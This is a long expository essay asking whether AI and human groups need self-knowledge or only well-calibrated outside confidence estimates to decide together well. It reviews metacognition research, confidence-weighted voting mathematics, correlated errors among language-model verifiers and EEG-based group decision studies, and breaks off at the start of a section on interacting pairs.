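# Whether coordination requires self-knowledge or only well-calibrated outside estimates

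## Why might working together require knowledge of one's own mind?

People who have to decide something together often disagree about the facts, and they commonly settle the matter by asking which of them is surer. Suppose two people watch a screen on which a faint pattern appears in one of two brief displays. One thinks it came in the first display, the other in the second, and neither can look again. If one says they "saw it well" and the other says they "couldn't see", they go with the one who saw it well. Frith (2012), in *The role of metacognition in human social interactions*, reports that Danish-speaking pairs in such an experiment improvised their own confidence scales from phrases such as these, and that the pairs who settled quickly on a few phrases gained most from deciding jointly.

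The method works only if the surer person is also, more often than not, the one who is right. Each person therefore needs some sense of how well they saw the screen, and has to convey it to the other. One theory holds that humans have explicit self-knowledge, the ability to think and say "I'm sure" or "I'm doubtful", because sharing it lets them act together. AI systems now work with people and with each other, and these groups also have to decide whose answer to follow. But a partner in the screen task only needs to know how likely the other person is to be right, and in principle somebody else could supply that estimate, so an AI system may not have to know its own mind to be a good partner.

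### What the terms mean

Metacognition means representing a property of one's own cognitive process, such as its reliability, and using that representation. Shea, Boldt and colleagues (2014), in *Supra-personal cognitive control and metacognition*, give an example from vision. The average firing rate of a group of neurons may represent the length of a line, while the spread of firing rates across the group carries information about how reliable that estimate is. This is metacognition only if some process uses the spread to weight the estimate, rather than the brain just containing the information.

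Metacognition has an implicit form, which guides behaviour without being reportable, and an explicit form, which a person can report and reason about. Frith describes a study of skilled typists in which the two forms disagreed. The experimenters altered the text on the screen, correcting some of the typists' errors and inserting others. The typists slowed down after their real errors, even those corrected on the screen, but not after the inserted ones. Yet many of them accepted the blame for the inserted errors and were unaware of the corrected ones. Heyes, Bang and colleagues (2020), in *Knowing Ourselves Together*, add a practical test for telling the forms apart. Explicit metacognition depends on working memory, so it suffers when a person has other things to keep in mind, while implicit metacognition mostly does not.

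Researchers who study large language models, the systems behind AI chatbots, use the word "metacognition" more loosely. In *Metacognition in LLMs*, Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) found no agreed definition in the field and noted that the word often refers to any routine in which a model reviews and revises its own output.

A self-report is a confidence statement that the system itself produces, by whatever process. Introspection is stricter. It means forming a judgement about one's own internal state by a route that depends on that state, and not only on cues an observer could also use. People can give fluent self-reports without introspecting. In another experiment that Frith describes, people chose between two jams, then tasted their choice again and explained it. Sometimes the experimenters handed them the jam they had rejected. In more than half of these cases, people failed to notice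 the swap and gave reasons for a choice they had not made.

Researchers disagree about how strictly to define introspection in AI. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) uses a definition that does not require immediate or privileged access. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) argues that this definition is too broad. It would include a model that estimates its own temperature, the setting that controls how random its wording is, by prompting itself and reading the output, though anyone else could do the same with the same amount of computation. The paper proposes instead that introspection must be more reliable than any method an outsider could run with equal or less computation. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) also prefers this definition.

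*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) requires an introspective report to be accurate and to depend causally on the state it describes. That dependence must run inside the model, not through text the model has already written, and the report must come from a representation of the state rather than a direct translation of the state into words. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) separates privileged access from second-order computation, which is monitoring a process as opposed to just running it. A model could predict its own answer by working the answer out internally and reading off the result, which would be access without monitoring. Access is what matters for a joint decision, because a group gains something extra from a member's self-knowledge only where the member can tell it something it could not learn as easily in another way.

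The other ways are called external estimates. An external estimate is a probability that a system's answer is correct, produced by something other than the system's own judgement about itself. A colleague who has kept count of how often you are right can give one. For an AI system, it might come from a probe, which is a small classifier that predicts correctness from the model's internal activations, or from a verifier, which is a separate model that reads the question and the answer. It might also come from post-hoc calibration, which uses a function fitted on past results to convert raw confidence scores into probabilities that match observed accuracy.

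A confidence signal can be judged on its calibration and its discrimination, wherever it comes from. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that answers given 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. Discrimination is how well the signal separates right answers from wrong ones. The counts below come from an invented example of forty answers in Friedemann, Bang and Yeung, in *Cognitive Neuroscience of Metacognition*. The last column is calculated from those counts.

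| Stated confidence (%) | Right answers | Wrong answers | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–19 | 0 | 6 | 0% |
| 20–39 | 4 | 3 | 57% |
| 40–59 | 6 | 2 | 75% |
| 60–79 | 6 | 2 | 75% |
| 80–100 | 11 | 0 | 100% |

A common measure of discrimination is the area under the curve (AUC). Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, define it as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The table's 27 right and 13 wrong answers make 351 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 287 pairs, and 36 are ties. Counting each tie as half gives (287 + 18) / 351, or about 0.87, which is good discrimination. Calibration is poorer. Answers in the 20–39 confidence band were right 57% of the time, so this person was underconfident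 there. Steyvers and Peters report that GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model since surpassed by newer ones, was overconfident on multiple-choice questions, with an AUC of 0.778.

### From one head to two

Shea and colleagues start from the observation that monkeys, rats and pigeons behave as though they can tell when they are unsure. They decline difficult trials for a smaller but certain reward, or place lower bets on a decision they have just made. Humans also do much of this without awareness. If this implicit metacognition is so widespread and useful, it is not obvious what explicit metacognition adds.

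Knowledge of one's own mind may add very little to coordination within a single person. Different senses and habits of response compete to control what a person does, and the person can learn automatically, through experience, which to rely on in which conditions. This learning can use signals of reliability as it uses any other cue. Such signals include the spread of activity in a population of neurons, the time a process took to finish, and a conflict between two half-prepared responses. The person doesn't have to put any of these signals into words, or even be aware of them.

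This arrangement doesn't work between two people, because each person's learning processes have direct access only to the reliability signals in their own head. Some joint action is possible without sharing those signals, since people can synchronise their movements just by watching each other's limbs. But when success depends on whose perception is better at that moment, a pair that ignores reliability makes poor use of its information. Shea and colleagues propose broadcasting as the remedy. Each person selects some of the signals, puts them into a form that can be reported, and sends them to the other, so that the pair can choose between its members' perceptions much as one brain chooses between sight and touch. Shea and colleagues call this supra-personal control, and suggest that it is the distinctive role of explicit metacognition.

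This differs from the older idea that we understand our own minds in order to read other people's. Shea and colleagues caricature the contrast with two hunters after a rabbit. In the older account, metacognition lets one hunter infer that the other has seen the rabbit, while in theirs it lets a hunter tell his partner that his own estimate of the rabbit's location is fairly reliable at the moment.

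They assign explicit metacognition three functions. One is to make reliability signals available for report, as the hunter does. Reporting a judgement explicitly may make it less efficient. *Implicit manifestation of prospective metacognition in betting choices enhances its efficiency* found that people's judgements about their coming performance were more efficient when shown in bets than when expressed explicitly.

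People also have to work out how to act on a signal such as low confidence. It might mean that the group should try harder, start again, or give one member's opinion little weight, and the feeling alone doesn't show which. People learn rules for interpreting these signals and can teach them to others. Someone who runs out of ideas while naming as many animals as possible can learn from others to go through subcategories, such as farm animals and then pets. Heyes and colleagues mention children who learn that an obvious-looking answer on a verbal comprehension test may be a trap, and that they should reread the question.

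The remaining job is to construct an estimate when no single good signal exists, by combining several weak cues such as how quickly an answer came and how familiar it seems. This leaves more room for error. Heyes and colleagues describe a study of eyewitness memory in which people tried to recognise faces they had seen before, and some of the test photographs were brightly lit. The brightness made people less accurate but more confident, presumably because a bright face is easier to process and they mistook that ease for recognition.

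The brain may not combine its cues into one explicit estimate. Friedemann and colleagues note that brain studies have found traces of confidence in many different regions, and they consider the possibility that separate cues feed directly into separate adjustments of behaviour, with a feeling of confidence occurring alongside. If so, the third job would be rarer than the theory implies, but the point about access would still hold because it doesn't depend on the number of signals.

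### How much the theory claims

Shea and colleagues make the modest claim that explicit metacognition plays this role when people coordinate successfully. They also make a bolder claim, that it evolved for this purpose and that its private use, to manage one's own thinking, came later as a side effect. They raise, but do not argue for, the more radical idea that the whole system of slow, deliberate thought evolved to select and broadcast metacognitive signals.

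They say that "the evidence for our hypothesis is limited". The preliminary support they cited in 2014 was that instructions and beliefs readily alter people's explicit metacognition, and that exchanging confidence can make a group more accurate, as Bahrami and colleagues had found with pairs of observers. They left the rest as predictions, such as that in a new joint task, stopping people from talking about how sure they are would harm performance in a way that stopping them from talking about the task itself would not.

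The bolder version has since had a mixed reception. Heyes and colleagues, who include three of the original authors besides Heyes, now stress cultural learning over genes, arguing that children learn explicit metacognition from the people around them, much as they learn to read. *Conversation and the evolution of metacognition* emphasizes reading other minds and the demands of conversation, such as noticing that one has not understood and asking for clarification. Dunstone and Caldwell (2018), in *Cumulative culture and explicit metacognition*, report objections to earlier steps in the argument. Some psychologists doubt that thought divides into two systems. Also, an animal that declines a hard trial may be anxious, or equally drawn to two risky options, without representing its own uncertainty. If so, much of the puzzle about animals disappears, though one person's learning processes still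 cannot access another's signals.

Meyer, Proft and colleagues (2026), in *Three‐year‐old Children Make Explicit Metacognitive Judgments*, reasoned that if explicit metacognition is social at root, young children should show it first when a partner depends on them. They ran four preregistered studies with 195 children. An adult partner had to name a hidden toy animal to win a sticker, and asked the child for the answer. In the crucial trials, the child knew which animals it might be but had no clear view of the one in the box. Three-year-olds admitted that they did not know in 81% of those trials in one study and 63% in another, compared with 22% and 30% in earlier experiments where the adult asking already knew the answer. In a control study with the same materials but no partner, they did so in 45% of trials, which was not significantly different from the matched social version. Some of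 the improvement therefore evidently came from a clearer task, which weakens the support for a social origin.

The modest version is easier to accept, but it describes only how people work together and leaves open whether a group could do so without self-knowledge. Honeybees manage without it. As Frith notes, a swarm choosing a nest site decides better than its individual members, using the waggle dance, which is presumably automatic. He replies that bees can apply this method only to a few predetermined problems, while two people can invent a scale of confidence for a task they have never met before. This is a fair reply, but it supports only the claim that self-knowledge makes coordination more flexible, which is weaker than the claim that coordination requires it.

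### A barrier that belongs to brains

The argument depends entirely on the fact that people cannot read each other's brains. If I could inspect your reliability signals directly, you would not need to select them, put them into words and communicate them to me.

Even people can partly judge each other's confidence from the outside. Heyes and colleagues include posture, gesture, facial expression and tone of voice among the things that reveal it. Frith suggests that we may even read other people's confidence more accurately than our own, because we can see how fast and how vigorously they act. But people working together at a screen can't look inside each other's heads or stop to score a few thousand of each other's past answers.

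Whoever runs an AI model can routinely record its activations while it works and test it on thousands of questions with known answers to see when it fails. Researchers can also change the activations. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* alters a model's hidden state, leaves the visible input unchanged, and checks whether the model's report changes accordingly. A simpler measurement uses the probability a language model assigns to each possible next word or word-piece, and so to each option in a multiple-choice question. Steyvers and Peters note that confidence taken from those probabilities usually separates right from wrong answers better than the confidence the model states in words.

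Outside tools and rules might then handle all three jobs. Recording captures the signal without the model having to put it into words. A trained probe or verifier combines weak cues into one estimate. The group's designers could set a rule for what low confidence implies, such as weighting each answer by its estimated chance of being right. But a fixed rule may work badly when a system has to notice halfway through a long task that the task is beyond its abilities and that it should ask for help.

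How open a model is to inspection depends on who is looking. A company can inspect its own model, but another company's system negotiating with that model over the internet has access only to what the model writes. This barrier is like the one between human minds, except that the reasons for it are commercial instead of biological. The outside system can still keep a record of the model's past answers.

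Even if people need self-knowledge to work together, concluding that any agent does requires a further premise, and writers on AI do not always supply one. Johnson, Karimi and colleagues (2024), in *Imagining and building wise machines*, observe that metacognitive strategies are critical to how humans cooperate, "suggesting the same may be true for AI". They also allow that machine metacognition could look quite different, because much of human metacognition is an adaptation to scarce mental resources. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) predicts that metacognitive awareness will emerge among AI agents that pass their uncertainties to each other. But one of the methods it recommends is uncertainty quantification, which can attach a number to an answer without the model judging itself. The neuroscientist Michael Graziano similarly claims that machines with a form of awareness would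 cooperate better.

The missing premise would have to be something like the claim that an AI system holds information about its own reliability that only the system can extract. This depends partly on whether the system has private information, meaning information about its correctness that is present in its internal states and that nobody can recover from the question, the answer or another system. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the results mixed on whether models have privileged access to their own states in general. Private information would also not be enough to establish the premise, because outsiders can read internal states with a probe.

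Three answers are still possible. The first is that self-knowledge is necessary. If so, a group that relies on outside estimates should lose accuracy that no better probe, verifier or correction can restore. The second is that self-knowledge is one of several sufficient means. The group benefit, which is the amount by which the joint decision beats a baseline such as the best member or a majority vote, would then depend on how good the confidence numbers are, regardless of their source. The third is that self-knowledge is useful for only some jobs. A group could use outside estimates to decide whose answer to follow, but a system that has to decide what to do about its own doubt mid-task, with nobody measuring it, would still need some knowledge of itself.

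## What does a group decision need from a confidence estimate?

When two people disagree about what they saw, following the more confident one helps only to the extent that their talk about confidence conveys useful information. Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2010) set out to measure that information in *Optimally interacting minds*. In their version of the screen task, each display had six striped patches, and one patch in one of the displays had slightly higher contrast than the rest. Each person privately chose a display before any discussion, and both learned the right answer after the pair gave a joint answer.

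The researchers measured each person's sensitivity, s, by how sharply their choices changed as the contrast difference grew. They measured the pair's joint sensitivity the same way and compared it with four models of what the partners might be sharing. The table's last two columns apply each model's formula to an equal pair and an unequal one.

| What the partners share | Sensitivity of the pair | s₁ = 1, s₂ = 1 | s₁ = 1, s₂ = 0.3 |
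|---|---|---|---|
| Only their choices, with a coin toss when they disagree | (s₁ + s₂)/2 | 1.00 | 0.65 |
| Their choices, plus experience of who is right more often | the larger of s₁ and s₂ | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Their confidence on each trial | (s₁ + s₂)/√2 | 1.41 | 0.92 |
| What each one sensed and how reliable it was, separately | √(s₁² + s₂²) | 1.41 | 1.04 |

A very unequal pair that shares confidence does worse than its better member would alone, with a sensitivity of 0.92 against 1. Confidence combines the strength of a person's impression and its reliability in one number, and the listener cannot separate the two, as Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues explain in *What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition* (2012). Suppose a person senses a contrast difference x between two displays, blurred by noise of typical size σ, so that sensitivity is proportional to 1/σ.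 In the model, each person communicates x/σ, and the pair adds the two ratios and chooses the display that the sum favours. Dividing by σ gives both reports the same amount of noise, so the poor observer's noise counts for as much as the good observer's. The pair does worse than its better member when the weaker one's sensitivity is below √2 − 1, or about 41%, of the better one's.

A listener who also knew both people's sensitivities could multiply each report by that person's sensitivity before adding them. This would raise the unequal pair's sensitivity from 0.92 to 1.04. A tally of each person's past answers would supply the individual sensitivities, so they don't have to come from introspection.

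### What the pairs actually shared

Fifteen pairs whose members had similar sensitivities did significantly better than the better member alone, which rules out the two models without confidence. The two remaining models make nearly the same prediction for equal partners, so in a further experiment with 11 pairs, Bahrami and colleagues secretly added visual noise to one partner's display, to both or to neither, at random from trial to trial. When only one partner had the noise, the pairs did not reliably do better than the better member, and they did worse in most cases where one partner's sensitivity was below 40% of the other's. The results fitted the confidence formula and fell well short of what the formula for separate sharing predicts.

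The partners could not have corrected for the noise because they didn't know anyone had added it. The experimenters knew, and could have told the pair whose report to discount. Bahrami and colleagues acknowledge that the pairs may have exchanged both facts and used them badly, although the researchers never heard a pair discuss the two separately.

Pairs had to talk about their confidence to beat their better member, but they did not have to learn the right answers. Eleven pairs who talked but never found out whether they were right still beat their better members. Another 14 pairs learned the right answer after every trial but could share only their choices, and they did no better than their better member. Using past results more cleverly would not have helped them, because with two votes and one fixed reliability for each person, the best policy is always to follow the more reliable person.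 An outside estimate of one number per member, such as an AI model's average test score, has the same limit in a group of two. To beat its better member, a pair needs an estimate that changes from question to question.

The partners don't have to put that estimate into words. *Haptic communication optimises joint decisions and affords implicit confidence sharing* applies the same formula to pairs who communicated by touch.

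### How much each vote should count

A group of three or more has to decide when a confident minority should overrule an unsure majority. Suppose that a question has two possible answers, equally likely beforehand, and that the members' errors are independent once the truth is fixed. A member who is right with probability p has odds of p/(1 − p) of being right. To combine several members, multiply the odds of those on one side and divide by the odds of those on the other. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so that each vote gets the weight

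w = ln(p/(1 − p))

and the group chooses the side with the larger total. Meyen, Sigg and colleagues (2021), in *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting*, give this derivation.

Suppose Ana answers yes with a 90% chance of being right, while Ben and Carl each answer no with a 60% chance. Ana's odds of being right are 9, so her log-odds weight is 2.20. Ben and Carl each have odds of 1.5 and a weight of 0.41, or 0.81 together. The group therefore answers yes, with odds of 9/(1.5 × 1.5) = 4, which is an 80% chance of being right. A majority vote would have answered no, with a 20% chance of being right. The weights don't have to be exact, since any set that lets Ana outvote the other two together leads to the same decisions. *Casting votes of antecedents play a key role in successful sequential decision-making* makes the general point that log-odds weights are optimal but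 are not the only optimal weights.

If Ben and Carl each claim 90% but are still right only 60% of the time, all three votes weigh 2.20. The group then answers no and calculates a 90% chance of being right, when the real chance is 20%. If the three have these accuracies on every question, correct weights would make the group always follow Ana and score 90%. The inflated claims turn the decision into a majority vote, which scores 79%. Confidence can even be so badly biased that a plain majority vote beats the weighted one, as Meyen, Göppert and colleagues point out in *Information-Theoretic Measures of Metacognition* (2025).

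Post-hoc calibration fixes the mistake. Anyone with a record of Ben's and Carl's past answers can see that they are right 60% of the time when they say "90%", and substitute 60% before the group votes. Ana's answer then wins again and the group's accuracy returns to 90%, even though Ben and Carl have learned nothing about themselves.

Human groups seem to do something like this weighting when they talk. In the 2021 study, Meyen and colleagues showed each of three students a different rapid sequence of red and blue disks, all generated by the same simulated coin. The students judged whether the coin was fair or biased towards red, stated their confidence, and then discussed their answers. The groups reached the best available decision in 76.2% of trials. Applying the log-odds rule to the students' private answers also gave 76.2%, while a majority vote gave 66.7%. The groups weighted their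 members somewhat more equally than the rule does. The study had only seven groups, and majority voting probably trails by less in everyday decisions, because the researchers designed half of the trials so that one confident member ought to outvote the other two.

### Why calibration is not enough

Ben and Carl's numbers were wrong on average, but a group can also fail when everyone's numbers are exactly right on average. Suppose two observers each see half of their trials clearly. Each is right 90% of the time on clear trials and 50% of the time on the rest, which makes each right 70% of the time overall. Whether one observer sees a trial clearly is independent of whether the other does.

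Suppose two people are each right 70% of the time and always report 70% confidence. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their reports never favour one person over the other. The pair can only toss a coin when they disagree, so together they are also right 70% of the time.

Suppose instead that each reports 90% on clear trials and 50% on unclear ones. They are still perfectly calibrated, but now the pair can follow whoever saw the trial clearly. At least one of them sees clearly in three trials out of four. The pair is right on 90% of those and guesses on the rest, so its score is ¾ × 90% + ¼ × 50% = 80%. Each person's discrimination has risen from an AUC of 0.5 to about 0.74, with no improvement in eyesight.

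Meyen and colleagues calculated how large this effect can be for three independent, perfectly calibrated members who are each right 70% of the time and whose answers are combined optimally. If the members' confidence never varies, the group is right 78.4% of the time. If it varies as in standard models of perception, which assume bell-shaped noise, the group is right 82% of the time. The best case is 89.2%, when each member knows the answer 40% of the time and guesses the other 60%. All three guess in 0.6³, or 21.6%, of cases, and the group is wrong in half of those, so it errs 10.8% of the time.

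People show some of the same pattern. Pescetelli, Rees and Bahrami (2016), in *The Perceptual and Social Components of Metacognition*, adjusted the difficulty of a visual task so that everyone was right about 71% of the time, and had people bet between 20 pence and one pound on each answer. Across 16 pairs, those whose bets better separated right answers from wrong ones gained more from deciding jointly (correlation 0.59). Gains were measured against the average of the two members, which is easier to beat than the better member. Joint decisions also stayed closer to the choice of whoever had bet more on that trial, and people did not learn to favour the partner whose bets were more informative. A person can therefore influence a group without having good discrimination, as Ben and Carl did when they misled theirs.

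### The source of the number

None of these calculations depends on how a member arrived at a number. If Ana's 90% came from a colleague's record of her work on similar questions, the odds would still be 4 to 1.

A voting rule takes the members' answers, a, and the confidence signals attached to them, s, and returns a group answer. Its accuracy is the sum of P(a, s, y) over all cases where the group answer equals the truth, y. If outside estimates replace the members' self-reports and occur together with the answers and the truth in the same proportions, every P(a, s, y) stays the same, and so does the accuracy of every voting rule. It therefore makes no difference to accuracy whether the signals come from introspection, a probe or a table of past results.

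Researchers who study group decisions already reason this way. Meyen and colleagues deliberately ignore the internal mechanism that produces a confidence rating, and apply their results to both people and algorithms. They hesitate to call what they measure metacognition, because an algorithm's confidence may reflect only the strength of the signal it received. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), Amin, Bennouna and colleagues define the value of a signal as the most it can reduce expected loss. That value depends only on the task and on how the signal and the truth occur together.

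An outside estimate can also replace a self-report without matching it exactly. Suppose a verifier sorts a member's answers into ten confidence levels, and merging some of those levels would reproduce the member's own "sure" and "unsure". A group that uses the verifier well can then do at least as well as one that uses the self-report, since it can always merge the levels to recover the self-report.

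The argument is hard to dispute because it follows almost directly from the definition of accuracy. But it does not establish whether outside estimates can meet its conditions, which are more demanding than they look.

### The match must hold for the whole group

Two signals can be equally good for each member alone but differ in their value to the group. If the observers who report 90% on clear trials and 50% on unclear ones both see the same trials clearly, each person's accuracy, calibration and AUC stay the same. But the pair is now right on 90% of the clear trials and 50% of the others, or 70% overall, so they lose the ten points they had gained by sharing their confidence. Someone who tested an outside estimate on one member at a time would miss this difference.

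A verifier that serves every member of a group can introduce exactly this kind of overlap. When two members give the same wrong answer, a verifier that reads only the question and the answer receives the same input twice, and will usually return the same score. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two checkers both accept the same false claim:

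p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the rates at which the two checkers accept false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If each accepts 10% of false claims and their errors are uncorrelated, 1% of false claims get past both. With a correlation of 0.28, about 3.5% do. Counting one checker twice gives a correlation of 1, so 10% get past both, the same as with a single check.

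Separate estimates for each member are not necessarily independent either. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open-weight models, with between 1.7 billion and 405 billion parameters, judge the same fixed claims, and compared the models' written verdicts with probes on each model's activations. For a pair of models, both written verdicts accepted 13.3% of the false claims, while both probes accepted 9.1%. The probes did better only because they were more accurate, since their errors were at least as correlated as those of the written verdicts (0.28 against 0.25). Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation for one type of probe from 0.36 to 0.26, but reduced shared false acceptances only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, shared false acceptances rose slightly.

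Other studies of language models have found overlapping errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models (2025)* reports that models make more similar errors when they are more accurate, come from the same developer or share an architecture. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law? (2026)*, a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A different kind of judge may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges (2026)* found that language models and cheaper, faster "decision models" made correlated errors as graders.

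These results count against careless use of outside estimates, but they don't show that self-reports would do better. Models that make the same mistakes may also be confident about the same mistakes, just as two radiologists looking at the same blurred X-ray can both be wrongly sure. The choice depends on whether the errors in a particular set of self-reports overlap less than those in the outside estimates that would replace it, and only a test on the whole group can establish that.

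The rule for combining signals has to allow for the overlap too, since multiplying odds works only when there is none. Amin and colleagues describe a disease that affects one person in a thousand. A doctor and an AI system each flag 70% of the people who have it and wrongly flag 1% of those who don't. A single flag means a 6.5% chance of disease. Two independent flags raise the chance to 83.1%, which may well justify treatment. But if the AI system only repeats what the doctor has already seen, the chance is still 6.5% after two flags, and a doctor who treats them as independent will badly overestimate the chance of disease.

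Amin and colleagues therefore separate a signal's value on its own from what it adds to a particular partner's knowledge. If v(H) is the value of what a human knows and v(A, H) is the value of that knowledge combined with an AI signal, the signal adds v(A, H) − v(H), which can be close to zero even if the AI is very accurate. They also cite Peng and colleagues, who showed that without information about how two calibrated predictors' errors are related, no method of combining their predictions can in general guarantee a better prediction than both make alone.

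The match must also hold on the questions the group will face, and an estimate tested on other questions may not preserve it. Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector to find shared errors among the claims that two models both accepted. Its AUC was 0.82 on the kind of data it was trained on, but only 0.64 to 0.66 on datasets it had not seen.

### What recalibration can and cannot repair

Post-hoc calibration is the easiest outside correction to apply, but most versions cannot improve the ranking of a single member's answers. These versions are monotone, meaning that a higher raw score never becomes a lower probability, so a wrong answer that scored higher than a right one will still score at least as high afterwards. If a member reports 70% on every trial, the correction must turn every 70% into the same number, so it cannot help the group tell that member's right answers from the wrong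 ones.

The correction helped Ana's group because the problem was in how the members' confidence compared. Replacing Ben's and Carl's 90% with 60% moved both men below Ana without changing the order of either man's own answers. Helping the observers who always say 70% requires added information about which trials are clear. A verifier might get this information from the question, and a probe might get it from activity inside the model.

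### When members share more than numbers

The equivalence argument also assumes that the group decides using only the answers and signals, but people in conversation give reasons, ask questions and sometimes change their minds.

Blanchard, Aidman and colleagues (2026), in *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching*, tested what discussion adds to seeing a partner's answer and confidence. They gave 105 pairs of students general-knowledge questions. In one condition, each student saw the partner's answer and numerical confidence for five seconds, then answered again alone. In another, the pair discussed the question and had to agree on an answer. When at least one partner was habitually confident, discussion raised accuracy by about 10 percentage points, compared with 5 or 6 for seeing the partner's answer and confidence. Pairs of habitually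 unconfident students gained about as much from either condition.

The comparison is rough. Only ten questions counted in each condition, the accuracy scores were not very reliable, and the discussion always came after the exchange of numbers. Only the discussion required students to reach agreement. Still, students' initial confidence tracked accuracy less well in the discussion condition than in the number-exchange condition, so better confidence signals are unlikely to explain the larger gain from discussion.

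For the same reason, the equivalence argument doesn't cover AI systems that exchange arguments before they vote. If one system's signal of doubt leads another to recheck its work, replacing that signal can change the answers the group votes on.

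## Do human groups still gain when confidence is measured instead of reported?

Between 2014 and 2021, researchers at the University of Essex measured people's confidence by recording their brain activity while they made quick visual decisions. Groups still gained from deciding together when this measure replaced members' own reports of how sure they were. We should expect this if a group's accuracy depends only on how its members' answers and confidence signals line up with the truth. Measured confidence did slightly better than reported confidence in a direct comparison, but that comparison favoured measured confidence in some ways, and a later study got its best results by using both.

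### From a brain recording to a vote

The method goes back to *Collaborative Brain-Computer Interface for Aiding Decision-Making* (Poli, Valeriani and Cinel, 2014). Ten people compared two sets of three shapes, each shown for about a tenth of a second, and said as quickly as possible whether the sets were identical. Everyone worked alone on the same 224 trials while 64 scalp electrodes recorded the brain's electrical activity (an electroencephalogram, or EEG). On average, they got 12.5% of the trials wrong.

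The researchers estimated each person's confidence from EEG instead of asking for it, because they doubted that the answers would be objective. They assumed that people are usually less sure of their wrong answers, so they looked for signs in the EEG that an answer was wrong. The 1.5 seconds of EEG around each mouse click gave 24 readings from each electrode, or 1,536 numbers, which they compressed to 24. For each person, they then used linear regression to find the weighted sum of those 24 numbers that best separated past errors from past correct answers. On new trials, the higher this sum, the less the person's vote counted.

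Response time was a second measure of confidence, and it needed no training. The median was about 690 milliseconds for correct answers and 880 for wrong ones, so slower answers got less weight in the vote. A third scheme combined the two measures.

Poli and colleagues then formed groups by computer from every possible combination of the ten people. The table gives the average percentage of wrong group decisions.

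| Voting method | 2 people | 3 people | 4 people | 5 people | 8 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 12.50 | 7.23 | 7.23 | 5.28 | 4.31 |
| Weighted by response time | 10.27 | 7.16 | 6.18 | 5.10 | 3.92 |
| Weighted by EEG | 10.41 | 7.36 | 6.32 | 5.20 | 3.67 |
| Weighted by both | 9.74 | 7.18 | 5.96 | 5.12 | 3.95 |

A majority vote does no better with four people than with three, because a two-two split goes to a coin toss. Measured confidence helped mostly by settling such ties, and it barely changed the results for groups of three or five. Doing better than a coin toss is not very impressive, but groups of six or more also made fewer errors, on average, than the best of the ten participants, so they did more than follow whoever was most accurate.

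### A direct comparison

Three years later, the same laboratory tested whether this equipment worked better than asking people how sure they were (Valeriani, Cinel and Poli, 2017, *Group Augmentation in Realistic Visual-Search Decisions via a Hybrid Brain-Computer Interface*). In the main test, ten people each searched 320 arctic scenes for a polar bear among penguins. Each scene appeared for a quarter of a second, and a quarter of the scenes contained a bear. After each answer, participants rated their confidence from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. They worked alone, and the researchers again grouped them afterwards.

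The decoder in this study reduced each decision to three numbers. Two of them, x₁ and x₂, summarised the EEG after the scene appeared and around the click. To get each one, the researchers found the blend of electrodes whose signal varied most differently between a person's right and wrong answers, and took the logarithm of how much it varied. The third number was the response time, t. Logistic regression then converted the three into a probability of being right:

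p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + b₃t

The fitting procedure chose each person's b values so that p was high on trials that person got right and low on trials they got wrong. It used 288 trials for fitting and the other 32 for testing, and rotated through ten such splits, so each decoder weighted only decisions left out of its training. The group then added up the p values for "bear" and for "no bear" and chose the answer with the larger total. The rival method used the reported percentages instead of p.

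Measured confidence gave significantly more accurate decisions than reported confidence in groups of two, four, six and eight. The two methods tied in groups of three and nine, and reported confidence did better in groups of five and seven. Measured confidence beat a majority vote at every group size from two to nine, and reported confidence beat it at all but two sizes.

The advantage is less certain than four wins to two suggests, because all 45 pairs came from the same ten people. Each person belonged to nine pairs, and the larger groups overlapped even more, but the statistical tests treated the groups as separate. A single participant who gave unhelpful ratings could have affected the result at every group size.

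The decoder also had an advantage over the reports because it was trained on 288 of each person's past results to interpret their signals, while the reports went into the vote exactly as people gave them. Valeriani and colleagues tried rescaling the reports, for example by dividing them by each person's median rating, and saw no significant improvement. But this kind of rescaling doesn't account for whether the person was right, as post-hoc calibration would.

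Ties may have mattered too. With only eleven possible ratings, two people who disagree will sometimes report the same confidence, and the pair must then toss a coin. The decoder's probabilities vary continuously and would almost never tie. Avoiding ties would help most in even-sized groups, where measured confidence did better than reported confidence.

On the other hand, the voting rule may have made measured confidence less useful in larger groups. The z in the formula is the logarithm of the odds of being right, which is the ideal voting weight if people's errors are independent. Valeriani and colleagues used p as the weight instead. In a pair this makes no difference, because the person with the larger p also has the larger z. But suppose one of three people says "bear" with p = 0.88 and the others say "no bear" with p = 0.5 and p = 0.6. Adding the p values gives 0.88 against 1.10, so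 the group says there is no bear. Adding the log-odds gives 2.0 against 0.4, so the group says there is one. With p as the weight, someone who is guessing still gets more than half the vote of someone who is nearly certain. But a person who reported 0% confidence had no vote, which might be why reports did better in groups of five and seven.

The EEG may also have contributed less than one might expect, because much of what the researchers measured was available from response time, recorded by mouse click. In this experiment, combining EEG with response time was significantly better than response time alone only in groups of two, four and seven.

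### When partners see each other's answers

People in real groups influence each other, so Valeriani and colleagues ran another experiment in which pairs did the same search in separate rooms. Each partner gave an answer and a confidence rating, saw the other's answer and rating for two seconds, and then answered again. Neither partner was told the right answers. The researchers discarded one of the eight pairs because of a poor recording, leaving seven.

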